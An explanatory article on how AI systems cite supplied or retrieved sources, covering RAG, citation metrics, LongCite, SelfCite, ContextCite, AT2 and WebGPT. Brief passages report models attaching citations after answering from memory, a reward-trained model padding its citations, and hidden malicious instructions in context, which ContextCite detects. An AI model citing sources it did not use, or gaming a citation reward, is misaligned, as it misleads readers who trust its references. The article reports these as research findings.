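# Citing from supplied documents or from retrieved sources in AI answers: what can be verified and what it costs

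## What does it mean to ground an AI answer in a source?

Grounding an AI answer in a source means tying its claims to passages that a reader can open and check. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces fluent text whether or not a source supports it, and a citation lets the reader find out whether one does. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, count as a citation any web address, bibliographic reference or attributed snippet offered in support of a claim. They describe web search and document retrieval as standard features across all the major providers.

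A model can get its evidence in two ways. In context-only citation, also called internal grounding, a user or developer supplies documents with the question, and the model cites passages from them. In retrieval-based citation, a search step finds material in a larger collection or on the web and passes it to the model to cite. The two methods are more alike than their names suggest, and understanding how they differ requires a little background on how models handle text.

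### Tokens, the context window and parametric memory

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says that one token is roughly four characters in English, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Providers bill by the token, often at different rates for input and output.

The context window is the text a model can read at once when it answers. It holds the standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, search results, and the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to a working memory. The current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, which is about 750,000 English words, or several long novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

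A model can state a fact that isn't in its context window. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can then reproduce much of what that text contained. This stored information is its parametric memory, and a reader cannot inspect it to see where a fact came from. When the window contains documents, the model can draw on both the documents and its memory. Nothing in its ordinary operation keeps the two apart, so an answer can include a statement, sometimes a true one, that appears in none of the documents.

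### Retrieval-augmented generation

The knowledge stored in a language model's parameters is hard to revise and inspect. To address these problems, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method now known as RAG. The system retrieves passages relevant to the question, and the model reads them before it answers.

Their system started from a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. They split every article into separate chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all. A neural network, the document encoder, turned each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers that stands for its content), and the vectors went into an index built for fast search. All of this happened before anyone asked anything. When a question x arrived, another encoder turned it into a vector q(x) as well, and the system scored each chunk z by multiplying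 the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher the score, the better the match. Exponentials turned the scores into probabilities:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the chunk's vector. The system kept the best few chunks, five or ten during training, joined each to the question, and gave the result to a text generator.

In the 2020 version, the generator read the question with one passage at a time, and the system averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages with better retrieval scores. With larger context windows, a designer can put all the retrieved passages into a single prompt. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used this approach as its baseline. The prompt contained five numbered passages, the question, an instruction to cite by number, and two worked examples. This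 baseline performed close to the best of the more elaborate methods tested.

Citing is a separate step from retrieval and can go wrong even when retrieval works. Retrieval gives the model passages that may support an answer, and the model must then be instructed to cite them. The original RAG system produced answers without citations, so a user could inspect the passages it had fetched but could not see which passage supported which sentence.

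A model given retrieved passages still draws on what it learned in training, and it can combine the two in a single sentence without showing which part came from which. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on real search questions. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, it still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, whereas a system that could only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero. In another test, the system wrote a quiz clue that named two of Ernest Hemingway's novels. It relied on one passage to begin *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*, but its reliance on any particular passage faded after the first token of each title. The same generator completed the first title when given only "The Sun" and no retrieved passages.

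### One question, two routes

Suppose a lawyer at a company wants to know how much notice the company must give to end its agreement with a certain supplier.

In the first case she has the contract and pastes it in. Contracts fit easily in a model's context window. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 510 commercial contracts for research. They run to 9,283 pages, an average of about 18 each, though some exceed a hundred. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on part of that collection by putting the full text of a contract in the context window with questions about it. The models were asked to quote the exact sentences that answered each question, or to reply "no related clause". The longest contract tested had 301,000 characters, or about 75,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, which is less than a tenth of a million-token window.

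In the second case the lawyer has only the supplier's name and an archive of 50,000 contracts. If the contracts are as long as those in CUAD, and a page holds around 500 words, each takes about 12,000 tokens. The whole archive takes about 600 million, which would fill the window six hundred times, so it has to be searched first. Software has already split the contracts into passages and indexed them. When she asks her question, it finds the ten or so passages that match best and places them in the window. The model answers from those passages and cites them.

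By the time the model begins to write, the two cases are much the same, with a question and some text in the context window. The pointer, the part of a citation that identifies a place in the source, can also take the same form in both, such as a clause number or a range of characters (some systems number a document's sentences beforehand for this purpose). The cases differ in how the text was chosen. The lawyer who pasted in the contract chose it from her own files before she asked her question. In the archive, a search system selected text from 50,000 contracts after her question arrived. In systems such as WebGPT and Self-RAG, the model's output also determines when to search.

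A citation can be accurate even when the search has chosen the wrong document. Suppose the search returns a termination clause from an agreement that a later contract with the same supplier has replaced. The model can quote and cite the clause correctly and still give the wrong answer. The lawyer could also paste in the outdated contract herself, but she would know which file she had opened, and nobody would have to work out why a ranking formula ranked it highly.

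### Support and provenance

People who see a citation tend to infer that the cited passage establishes the claim and that the claim came from that passage. One can be true without the other. Support means that the cited passage is enough to establish the claim. Provenance is where the claim actually came from, either the passage or the model's parametric memory.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, illustrate the gap between support and provenance with a question about the capital of Germany. The model's weights already hold the answer, Berlin, and a search retrieves a document that also contains it. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document fully supports the answer, but the model may have answered entirely from memory and added the citation because the document happened to match.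 They call this post-rationalisation. Their test for provenance is whether the document causally influenced the claim.

If the document names Bonn instead, a model working from memory still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, and anyone who opens it finds a contradiction. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but comparing the claim with the passage reveals this only in the second. The opposite mismatch also occurs: a model may draw on a passage while writing and cite it, although the passage does not contain the claim. The citation then has provenance without support.

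Provenance matters because few people open every citation, and they take the ones they have checked as a guide to the rest. It hardly matters for a claim that the reader has already found in the cited passage. Suppose the supplier's contract has a notice period of 45 days, while 30 days is far more common in the text the model learned from. A model that habitually answers from memory will cite well where the contract is conventional but get the notice period wrong, which is where the lawyer most needed it to read the contract. Wallat and colleagues found this habit to be common in their experiments.

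The distinction between provenance and support also shows how two apparently opposed positions on when a system should add its citations can both be right. Some systems write the answer first and then look for supporting passages. Wallat and colleagues, who are concerned with provenance, call these citations unfaithful by design, since a passage found later cannot have shaped the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), who are concerned with support, recommend adding citations afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes work in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. In their human evaluation, every claim had proper backing in 78% of the answers with citations added or checked afterwards, against 69% of those in which the model cited as it wrote.

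Citations added after an answer is written may not support it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without documents, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages, but the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% for answers written from retrieved passages. Without documents, the model often wrote true statements that resembled nothing in the passages available to cite.

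### Measuring support

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the measures that most of this literature uses. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help to support the statement they accompany. Recall drops when claims lack backing, and precision drops when references are padding: a system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and terrible precision. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are:

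F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Liu, Zhang and Liang relied on human judges. A month later, Gao and colleagues automated recall and precision in a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which made the two measures standard. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, reports both on ALCE and adds F1.

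Here is how the scoring would go for an invented answer to the lawyer's question.

| Statement in the answer | Clauses cited | What the clauses establish |
|---|---|---|
| Either side may end the agreement on 60 days' notice. | 14.2 | The whole statement |
| Notice must be in writing and go to the registered office. | 14.3 and 22.1 | Half each; together, the whole statement |
| Fees remain due until the notice period ends. | 15.1 | The whole statement |
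| Leaving early carries no charge. | 15.4 | Nothing relevant; the clause covers returning equipment |

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations help support a statement, so precision is 80%. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.55, or about 77%.

The second row shows why the precision rule can't only test each clause by itself, since the statement needs both. ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant only if it doesn't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it. Removing either clause here would leave part of the statement unsupported, so both count. A citation also scores zero if all the citations for a statement together don't fully support that statement. Clause 15.4 would therefore still have scored zero if it had supported half of the last statement.

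ALCE replaces the human judge with an entailment check, in which a second model receives a passage and a claim and outputs 1 if the claim follows from the passage and 0 if it does not. The check does not test whether the passage is true, so a false claim can receive a 1 if it follows from a false source.

The check is fairly accurate but not a full substitute for a human. Gao and colleagues compared it with human annotators and found it accurate 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It is less accurate for precision because the checking model cannot detect partial support. When it flagged a citation as irrelevant, the annotators agreed in only about two-thirds of cases.

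A system can also get high citation scores without giving useful answers. When Gao and colleagues presented the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage as the source, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well as citations, and a citation score alone is poor evidence that a system is good.

Two systems can also have nearly the same F1 score but differ in recall and precision. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of citing for answers written by Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model. Llama's own citations had a recall of 61.4%, a precision of 58.1% and an F1 of 59.7. A much smaller model fine-tuned to add citations had a recall of 54.8%, a precision of 65.9% and an F1 of 59.8. A lawyer worried about unsupported claims would prefer Llama's citations, while one tired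 of opening irrelevant clauses would prefer the smaller model's.

The names of the measures are not fully settled. Saxena and colleagues use "citation recall" for the share of a reference list of correct citations that a system finds. This differs from the share of an answer's statements that are supported, because an answer could support every statement and still miss half the list.

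## How does a model cite from text it has been given?

A language model's only output is text, so it has to write its citations. It could copy each passage it relies on, but that takes many tokens and the copy may not match the original. Many systems instead number the sentences of a document before the model reads it, and the model cites them by number.

### Numbering the sentences

Take the lawyer who has pasted in her supplier's contract. Software splits the contract into sentences and puts a number in front of each one. Suppose two of them read:

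- 211: "Either party may terminate this agreement by giving 60 days' notice."
- 212: "Notice under this clause must be in writing."

The model receives the numbered contract, the lawyer's question, and an instruction to follow each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it. It writes that either side may end the agreement on 60 days' written notice, then adds the range 211–212 between a pair of markers. Software finds the markers, looks up the two sentences in its own copy of the contract, and displays them beside the statement as a quotation.

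The range takes only a few tokens, however long the sentences are. The software copies the text, so the model can't misquote it, though it can still pick the wrong numbers.

Some earlier systems cited chunks of a fixed length instead of sentences, which can cut a sentence in two. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a question about the laws that govern wastewater treatment in Canada. With 128-token chunks, the one cited for the Ontario Water Resources Act stopped halfway through a sentence, and the words explaining what the act does fell into the next chunk. With numbered sentences, the citation was to sentences 22–23, and the reader saw both in full.

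The model writes each statement before its citation. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, express this as two sampling steps:

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁ )

eᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, e₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ )

Here C is the numbered document, Q the question, rᵢ the statement the model is writing, and eᵢ the list of sentence numbers that follows it, which may be empty. The model writes each statement before it picks the numbers, so the citation can't change that statement. But the numbers stay in the context window and can affect later statements. Zhang and colleagues think this is useful in summaries, because the model can use the numbers to track which parts of the document it has already covered.

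A model can also get the citation format wrong, for instance by leaving out a marker. Open models often made such errors in 2024. To address this, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) gives the model up to three retries after an invalid citation, and tests constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format. Even with correct formatting, most answers cited only a few of the relevant documents, and the models favoured documents near the beginning.

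### The Citations feature in the Claude API

Anthropic offers sentence-level citation as a feature of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude. According to its documentation, *Citations*, a developer attaches documents to a request and turns citations on for all of them or none. Software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can then cite one or more consecutive sentences. Claude writes its citations in an internal format, which the software converts into quoted text and a location in the document.

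The form of the location depends on the type of document:

| Document | Smallest unit Claude can cite | Location returned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Sentence | Range of characters, counted from 0 |
| PDF | Sentence | Range of pages, counted from 1 |
| Custom content | Block defined by the developer | Range of blocks, counted from 0 |

The documentation's example is a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When a user asks about the colours, the answer comes back in several pieces, each with its own list of citations. The piece about the grass cites characters 0 to 20, and the piece about the sky cites characters 20 to 36. Each range stops just before its second number, so a citation to page 5 of a PDF has a start of 5 and an end of 6.

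Custom content lets the developer control the units, because the software does not split the blocks further. Anthropic recommends it for lists, transcripts and documents with special formatting. A developer could also use it for contracts, with one block for each clause.

The feature doesn't let Claude cite a document's title or any description the developer adds, though Claude reads both. Claude can't cite images either, so it can't cite a scanned PDF without extractable text. A prompt that asks only for structured data in JSON may produce few citations or none. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field instead, then checking that every field has a value and a citation, since the API guarantees neither.

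Poor sentence splitting can make citations too long. When Chuang and colleagues tried the feature soon after its launch in January 2025, it did not split Chinese text properly, and citations in the Chinese examples averaged about 800 tokens. They solved this by splitting the documents before sending them.

At the time of that test, Anthropic had not published how it trained Claude to cite, but academic groups have described their own training methods in detail.

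### LongCite: building training data from coarse to fine

Zhang and colleagues first measured how well models cite when a prompt only tells them to. They built LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of 1,000 questions and requests about long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judges the answers. To measure citation recall, it gives each statement 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. To measure precision, it marks each citation as relevant or irrelevant. Phrases such as "In summary" need no citation, so leaving them uncited doesn't lower the model's score.

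With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o reached a citation F1 of 65.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 67.2, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reached 19.7. GPT-4o's citations were long, averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences. Most of the models gave worse answers when they had to cite. GPT-4o's correctness score, for example, fell to 88% of its score without citations.

To train a model to do better, the team needed thousands of long documents with questions, answers and accurate citations. Writing these by hand would have taken far too long, so they had GLM-4, a commercial Chinese model, produce them in four steps:

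1. GLM-4 reads a document and writes a question and an answer, without citations.
2. Software cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and searches them, using each sentence of the answer as a query. GLM-4 reads the roughly 40 chunks this finds and adds chunk numbers to the answer.
3. GLM-4 looks at each cited chunk again, this time with the neighbouring chunks attached and all complete sentences numbered. It picks out the sentences that support the statement, or reports that there are none.
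4. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, because such an answer may have come from GLM-4's parametric memory.

The method is called "coarse to fine" because it narrows from chunks to sentences. The answer comes first because GLM-4, like the other models, answered less accurately when it had to cite at the same time.

The team obtained 44,600 training examples from 50,000 documents and used them to fine-tune two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write an answer and its citations in a single pass. The models scored 72.0 and 69.2 on LongBench-Cite, higher than the commercial models and the pipeline that had produced their training data, which scored 65.8. The fine-tuned models' citations were less than half as long as GPT-4o's.

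Training with citations also improved the answers. A second copy of the 8B model, trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed, scored 67.6 for correctness, against 71.7 for the copy trained with citations. The team also compared responses from the two 9B models by hand. The model trained to cite made up less and used the whole document, while the other relied heavily on the beginning.

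The models learned ranges more easily than scattered numbers. In one experiment, the team replaced the coarse-to-fine citations with individually retrieved sentences, which gave disconnected numbers such as 3, 7 and 15. The 9B model's citation F1 on one part of the benchmark fell from 63.6 to 50.1.

The team also tried retrieval within a single document, giving GLM-4 only the sentences that best matched the question instead of the whole text. Its citation F1 rose from 65.4 to 79.1, but its correctness dropped to 79% of the level it reached with the full document and no citations. The supporting sentences were easier to find among fewer candidates, but some of the information needed for a good answer was missing.

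### SelfCite: a reward from removing text

A stronger model supplies the citations in LongCite's training data. SelfCite, by Chuang and colleagues, aims to improve a model's citations without a stronger model. It uses context ablation, which means removing part of the context and measuring how the model's output changes. If a citation is good, removing the cited sentences should make the model much less likely to produce the statement, and keeping only those sentences should leave it about as likely to do so as before.

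Let r be the statement, C the full document, E the cited sentences, and C \ E the document without them. The model can calculate how probable it is that it would write r, word for word, given each version of the text. Two scores follow:

probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop measures whether the cited text is necessary, and the hold measures whether it is sufficient. When the two are added, log p(r | C) cancels out:

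reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

Suppose the statement about 60 days' written notice has a log-probability of −10 with the full contract, −12 with only sentences 211 and 212, and −25 with the contract minus those two sentences. The drop is −10 − (−25) = 15, and the hold is −12 − (−10) = −2. The reward is their sum, 13, which also equals −12 − (−25). If these are natural logarithms, removing the two sentences makes the statement about 3.3 million times less likely, while removing everything else makes it about seven times less likely.

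This reward can be too low when a document repeats information. If the contract states the notice period again in a schedule at the back, a citation to sentences 211 and 212 still fully supports the statement. But removing them leaves the schedule in place, so the drop in probability is close to zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a similar failure in an older method that removes one sentence at a time. Their example is a passage that states twice that Dispur is the capital of Assam. Removing either sentence changes little, so the method can't tell which one supports the answer.

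The formula also has no penalty for length. If the model cited the entire contract, E and C would be the same text, so the hold would be exactly 0. Removing the citation would leave nothing, so the log-probability would probably be −25 or lower, which would make the reward at least 15, more than the precise citation earned. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

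They use the reward in two ways. One is to sample ten candidate citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. In a summary of a government report on privacy law, for example, one statement needed sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's first attempt missed 302 and included 305, which was irrelevant. A candidate that listed only the three needed sentences received a higher reward.

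Sampling ten candidates every time is slow, so the alternative is to train the model to produce the better citation on the first attempt. The team had the model answer questions about 2,000 documents. For each answer, they paired the original citations with the highest-reward citations and trained the model to prefer the highest-reward ones.

The LongCite 8B model, used as the starting point, had a citation F1 of 73.8 in the researchers' own run of LongBench-Cite. Choosing the best of ten candidates raised this to 77.5. Training alone raised it to 77.9 without extra sampling, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

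#### When longer citations look like better ones

The citations with the highest reward were, on average, slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on such pairs can learn simply to cite more text. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by padding the worse citation with random nearby sentences when it was shorter, so that length no longer distinguished it from the better one.

Their tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, show how much this mattered. The lengths are averages over the whole benchmark.

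| Version of the 8B model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SelfCite | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Choosing the longest of ten candidates | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Choosing the highest reward of ten candidates | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Trained with lengths evened out | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Trained without evening out lengths | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
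| Trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without the correction, training nearly doubled the length of the citations and lowered F1. Too much training had a similar effect even with the correction. Recall rose in every version, so measuring recall alone would have missed part of the problem.

#### Comparison with Claude and with later models

In an appendix, Chuang and colleagues compare SelfCite with Anthropic's Citations feature running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Claude scored 81.3 and SelfCite 79.1. Claude's lead came from DuReader, a set of Chinese search questions, where it scored 93.2 and SelfCite 80.3. On the other four parts of the benchmark, Claude averaged 78.3 and SelfCite 78.8. Claude's citations had higher precision, above 94% on four of the five parts, while SelfCite had better recall on three.

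Comparable scores for newer models are scarce. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the English part of LongBench-Cite. With sentence-level citations, GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.0. These scores can't be compared with SelfCite's, because both models were prompted to cite without special training and a different model judged them. The scores are also a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable. *CAGE* (2026), a newer method for citing in long answers, was tested on other benchmarks and excludes LongCite and SelfCite from its comparisons because the tasks and evaluation methods differ.

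### Working out citations from the model's behaviour

SelfCite uses ablation to grade citations that a model has written. Ablation can also produce citations when the model has written none.

#### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take an ordinary answer and estimate how much each sentence of the document influenced it. Removing the sentences one by one would require a separate run of the model for each. Instead, they remove a random selection each time, with every sentence having an even chance of staying, and record how probable the original answer remains. After 32 to 256 runs they fit a simple equation to the results:

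log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

p is the probability of the original answer, d is the number of sentences, and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j stayed in and 0 if it was removed. The weight wⱼ is the estimated influence of that sentence, and b is a constant. The same procedure can score a single statement by using that statement's probability instead of the whole answer's.

In one example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Normally 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but most statements depend on only a handful of sentences, and the fitting method, LASSO, pushes the weights of the others to zero. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

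The weights measure how much each sentence influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still get a high weight, so the method can help find where an answer went wrong. It can also detect text that manipulates the model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

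To compare ContextCite with written citations, Chuang and colleagues turned its weights into citations. They kept the sentences with weights above a threshold, merged neighbours into ranges, and allowed at most four ranges per statement. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a citation F1 of 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. The same model had scored 19.7 when prompted to cite. The model often seems to have used suitable evidence without being able to write down where it was.

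#### Reading the attention heads

Running a model at least 32 extra times for each answer takes a lot of computation. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes, is a source of information that requires less. A model contains many attention heads. For every new token, each head assigns each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the head's output.

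One method is to average the attention weights over all the heads and cite the sentences with the highest totals. In the ContextCite experiments, this worked fairly well for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Heads have different functions, and many have little to do with looking up facts.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient and scores a sentence s by adding up the attention it received from all heads, each multiplied by its coefficient:

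score(s) = Σ θₕ · attentionₕ(s)

where θₕ is the coefficient of head h. They find the coefficients through ablation, choosing the values that best predict what happens when text is removed. This takes 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. It has to be done only once for each model.

In one of their examples, the model is given a report on an American football game and asked for the length of the kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal, which was 21 yards. One attention head in layer 19 attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of Rackers's three field goals. Two other heads attended to words with no apparent connection to the question. AT2 learns to give more weight to heads like the first.

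Once AT2's coefficients are learned, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run of the model. AT2 performed about as well as methods that use many ablations per answer, and coefficients learned from general-purpose examples worked almost as well as those learned for a specific task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged AT2 by how well it predicted the effect of removing text. They did not measure citation F1, so it isn't clear how often readers would find that its top-ranked sentences support the claim. AT2 also needs the model's attention weights, which developers can access in open models but generally not through commercial APIs.

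### Phrase, sentence or paragraph

Most of these methods cite individual sentences. A sentence is short enough to check quickly and usually makes sense when quoted, but it often depends on the sentences around it. Zhang and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o grade citations, and the people gave higher scores. For the LongCite 8B model's responses, the F1 was 82.6 with human grading and 67.4 with GPT-4o. One reason was that quoted sentences often contained expressions such as "he" or "our method", and GPT-4o couldn't identify what these referred to.

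Chen and colleagues argue for citing units smaller than a sentence. They use a passage about the Great Barrier Reef and ask when it became a UNESCO site. The relevant sentence includes the designation in 1981, but it also covers climate change and pollution and doesn't contain the reef's name. Their preferred citation drops the part about threats and adds the earlier clause with the name, so the reader sees two short fragments that are enough to confirm the answer.

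The team labelled 800 examples this way. A single whole sentence was the right citation in only 15% of them. In 35%, the sentence contained irrelevant material, and in 50%, the citation needed several separate pieces of text. These shares partly reflect how the team built the collection, which they wanted to cover all three situations.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on such examples matched the human labels better than the LongCite model did, with a word-overlap F1 of 65.5 against 53.3. The gap is expected, because LongCite was trained to cite whole sentences and fragments scored higher on this test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether readers verify answers faster or more accurately with the shorter citations.

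Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about length. They gave four models complete documents divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked for answers that cited the blocks. The models produced about 61,000 statements, which the team compared only when the total number of cited sentences was similar, so that larger blocks would not be rewarded just for containing more text.

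Citation F1 was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences. It was highest with blocks of four or eight in 12 of 16 comparisons, and with blocks of 16 or 32 in the other four comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, F1 was 37.2 with single sentences and 66.7 with blocks of eight. Block size hardly affected the correctness of the answers. The best block size varied with the task. For Llama-3.3-70B statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best size was four sentences for HotpotQA, where the answer combines separate facts, and 16 for summaries of government reports, where the evidence runs over long passages.

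These figures may exaggerate the benefit of larger blocks, because the scoring counts a block as relevant if any part of it is relevant, and a block of eight sentences passes that test more easily than a single sentence. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which doesn't have this bias, usually peaks before the largest block size. That is good evidence that larger blocks aren't always better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one sentence to eight comes from lenient scoring.

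The other reason is that the two groups of statements they compare may not be equally difficult. A statement that cites 8 to 15 sentences has exactly one citation when the model cites blocks of eight, but at least eight when it cites single sentences. A model that lists eight or more separate sentences is probably dealing with a complicated claim or has failed to find the right evidence. A simpler test in the same work avoids this problem, though not the lenient scoring. The team chose the best block size for each type of task on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. On average, F1 was 23% higher than with single sentences, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 52.0 to 67.5.

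A longer block also gives the reader more to read. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long checking citations takes, but they point out that single-sentence citations weren't always quick to check either. In the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences, models listed about nine separate sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant.

Both studies found that a lone sentence often lacks the context needed to verify a claim. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one sentence names Alberic III, but the family relationship that the answer asserts appears in the sentences that follow. Chen's team recommends adding the missing clause, whereas Wang's recommends citing the whole paragraph.

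A model can also choose the size of each citation. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to quote evidence while they reason, using anything from a name to part of a paragraph. The model copies the text instead of giving a number, so part of the reward depends on whether the quotation occurs in the source evidence. Another part depends on whether a second model can answer the question from the quotations alone, which is similar to SelfCite's probability hold. On five sets of questions, training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its average answer score from 56.0 to 58.4 and shortened its reasoning from 1,177 to 677 tokens.

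Developers who use Anthropic's feature can set the unit with custom blocks. For the lawyer's contract, one block per clause would keep the 60-day period together with the requirement that notice be in writing. She would have to read the whole clause to check the answer, but she should probably do that for a contract anyway.

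## How do WebGPT, Self-RAG and later search systems find and cite sources?

In basic RAG, software runs a single search with the user's question. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, let the model control the search. Many later systems do the same but differ from WebGPT in how the model learns to search and whether it records its evidence.

### WebGPT: browsing and quoting

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and needed about a paragraph of explanation.

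At each step, the model reads a text summary of the browser's state, which includes the question, the visible part of the current page and the actions so far. It replies with one command. The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary. The context window resets each time, so the model can't see anything the summary leaves out.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
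| Click on a link | Opens the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of some text |
| Scroll, go to the top, go back | Moves around a page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the current page as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing, then either starts the answer or skips it if the question is nonsensical or controversial |

Any other output uses up a turn and does nothing.

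To quote a page, the model writes out the extract it wants, or just the beginning and end of a long one. Software searches the current page for that text, ignoring capitalization, spacing and links, and saves the extract with the page's title and domain only if it finds a match. This check prevents the model from inventing a quotation. Systems with numbered sentences also prevent this, by having the software, rather than the model, copy the text.

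Browsing stops when the model gives the End command or reaches the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on quoted text. If it has saved at least one quote, the model then receives only the question and the numbered quotes, and writes an answer that cites the quotes by number. When asked why people consider certain words "bad", it saved five quotes from three websites and cited two of the quotes, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

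The check covers only the quotes, so the answer can still misstate a genuine quote or add something from the model's memory. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining false statements were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, and rarely wild inventions.

#### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training, because its original training data did not include the commands. Contractors therefore answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser, and the model learned to imitate their 6,209 demonstrations. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes.

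Contractors also compared pairs of answers written by models, each with its references, and chose the better one. They made 21,548 comparisons, at about ten minutes each. Most of these went into training a reward model, which reads a question, an answer and its references and outputs a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

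A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

The team tried two ways of using these scores. One was reinforcement learning, which trains the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The other, best-of-64, needs no further training. The model answers the question 64 times, and software keeps the answer with the highest score. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little extra benefit. One likely reason best-of-64 worked well is that each attempt can visit different websites, and the reward model evaluates the results of all 64 before one is chosen.

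People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first result is better evidence about the whole system because both sets of answers had references. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any. Neither figure measures how often a citation supports the sentence it is attached to.

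#### Nakano and colleagues' worries about references

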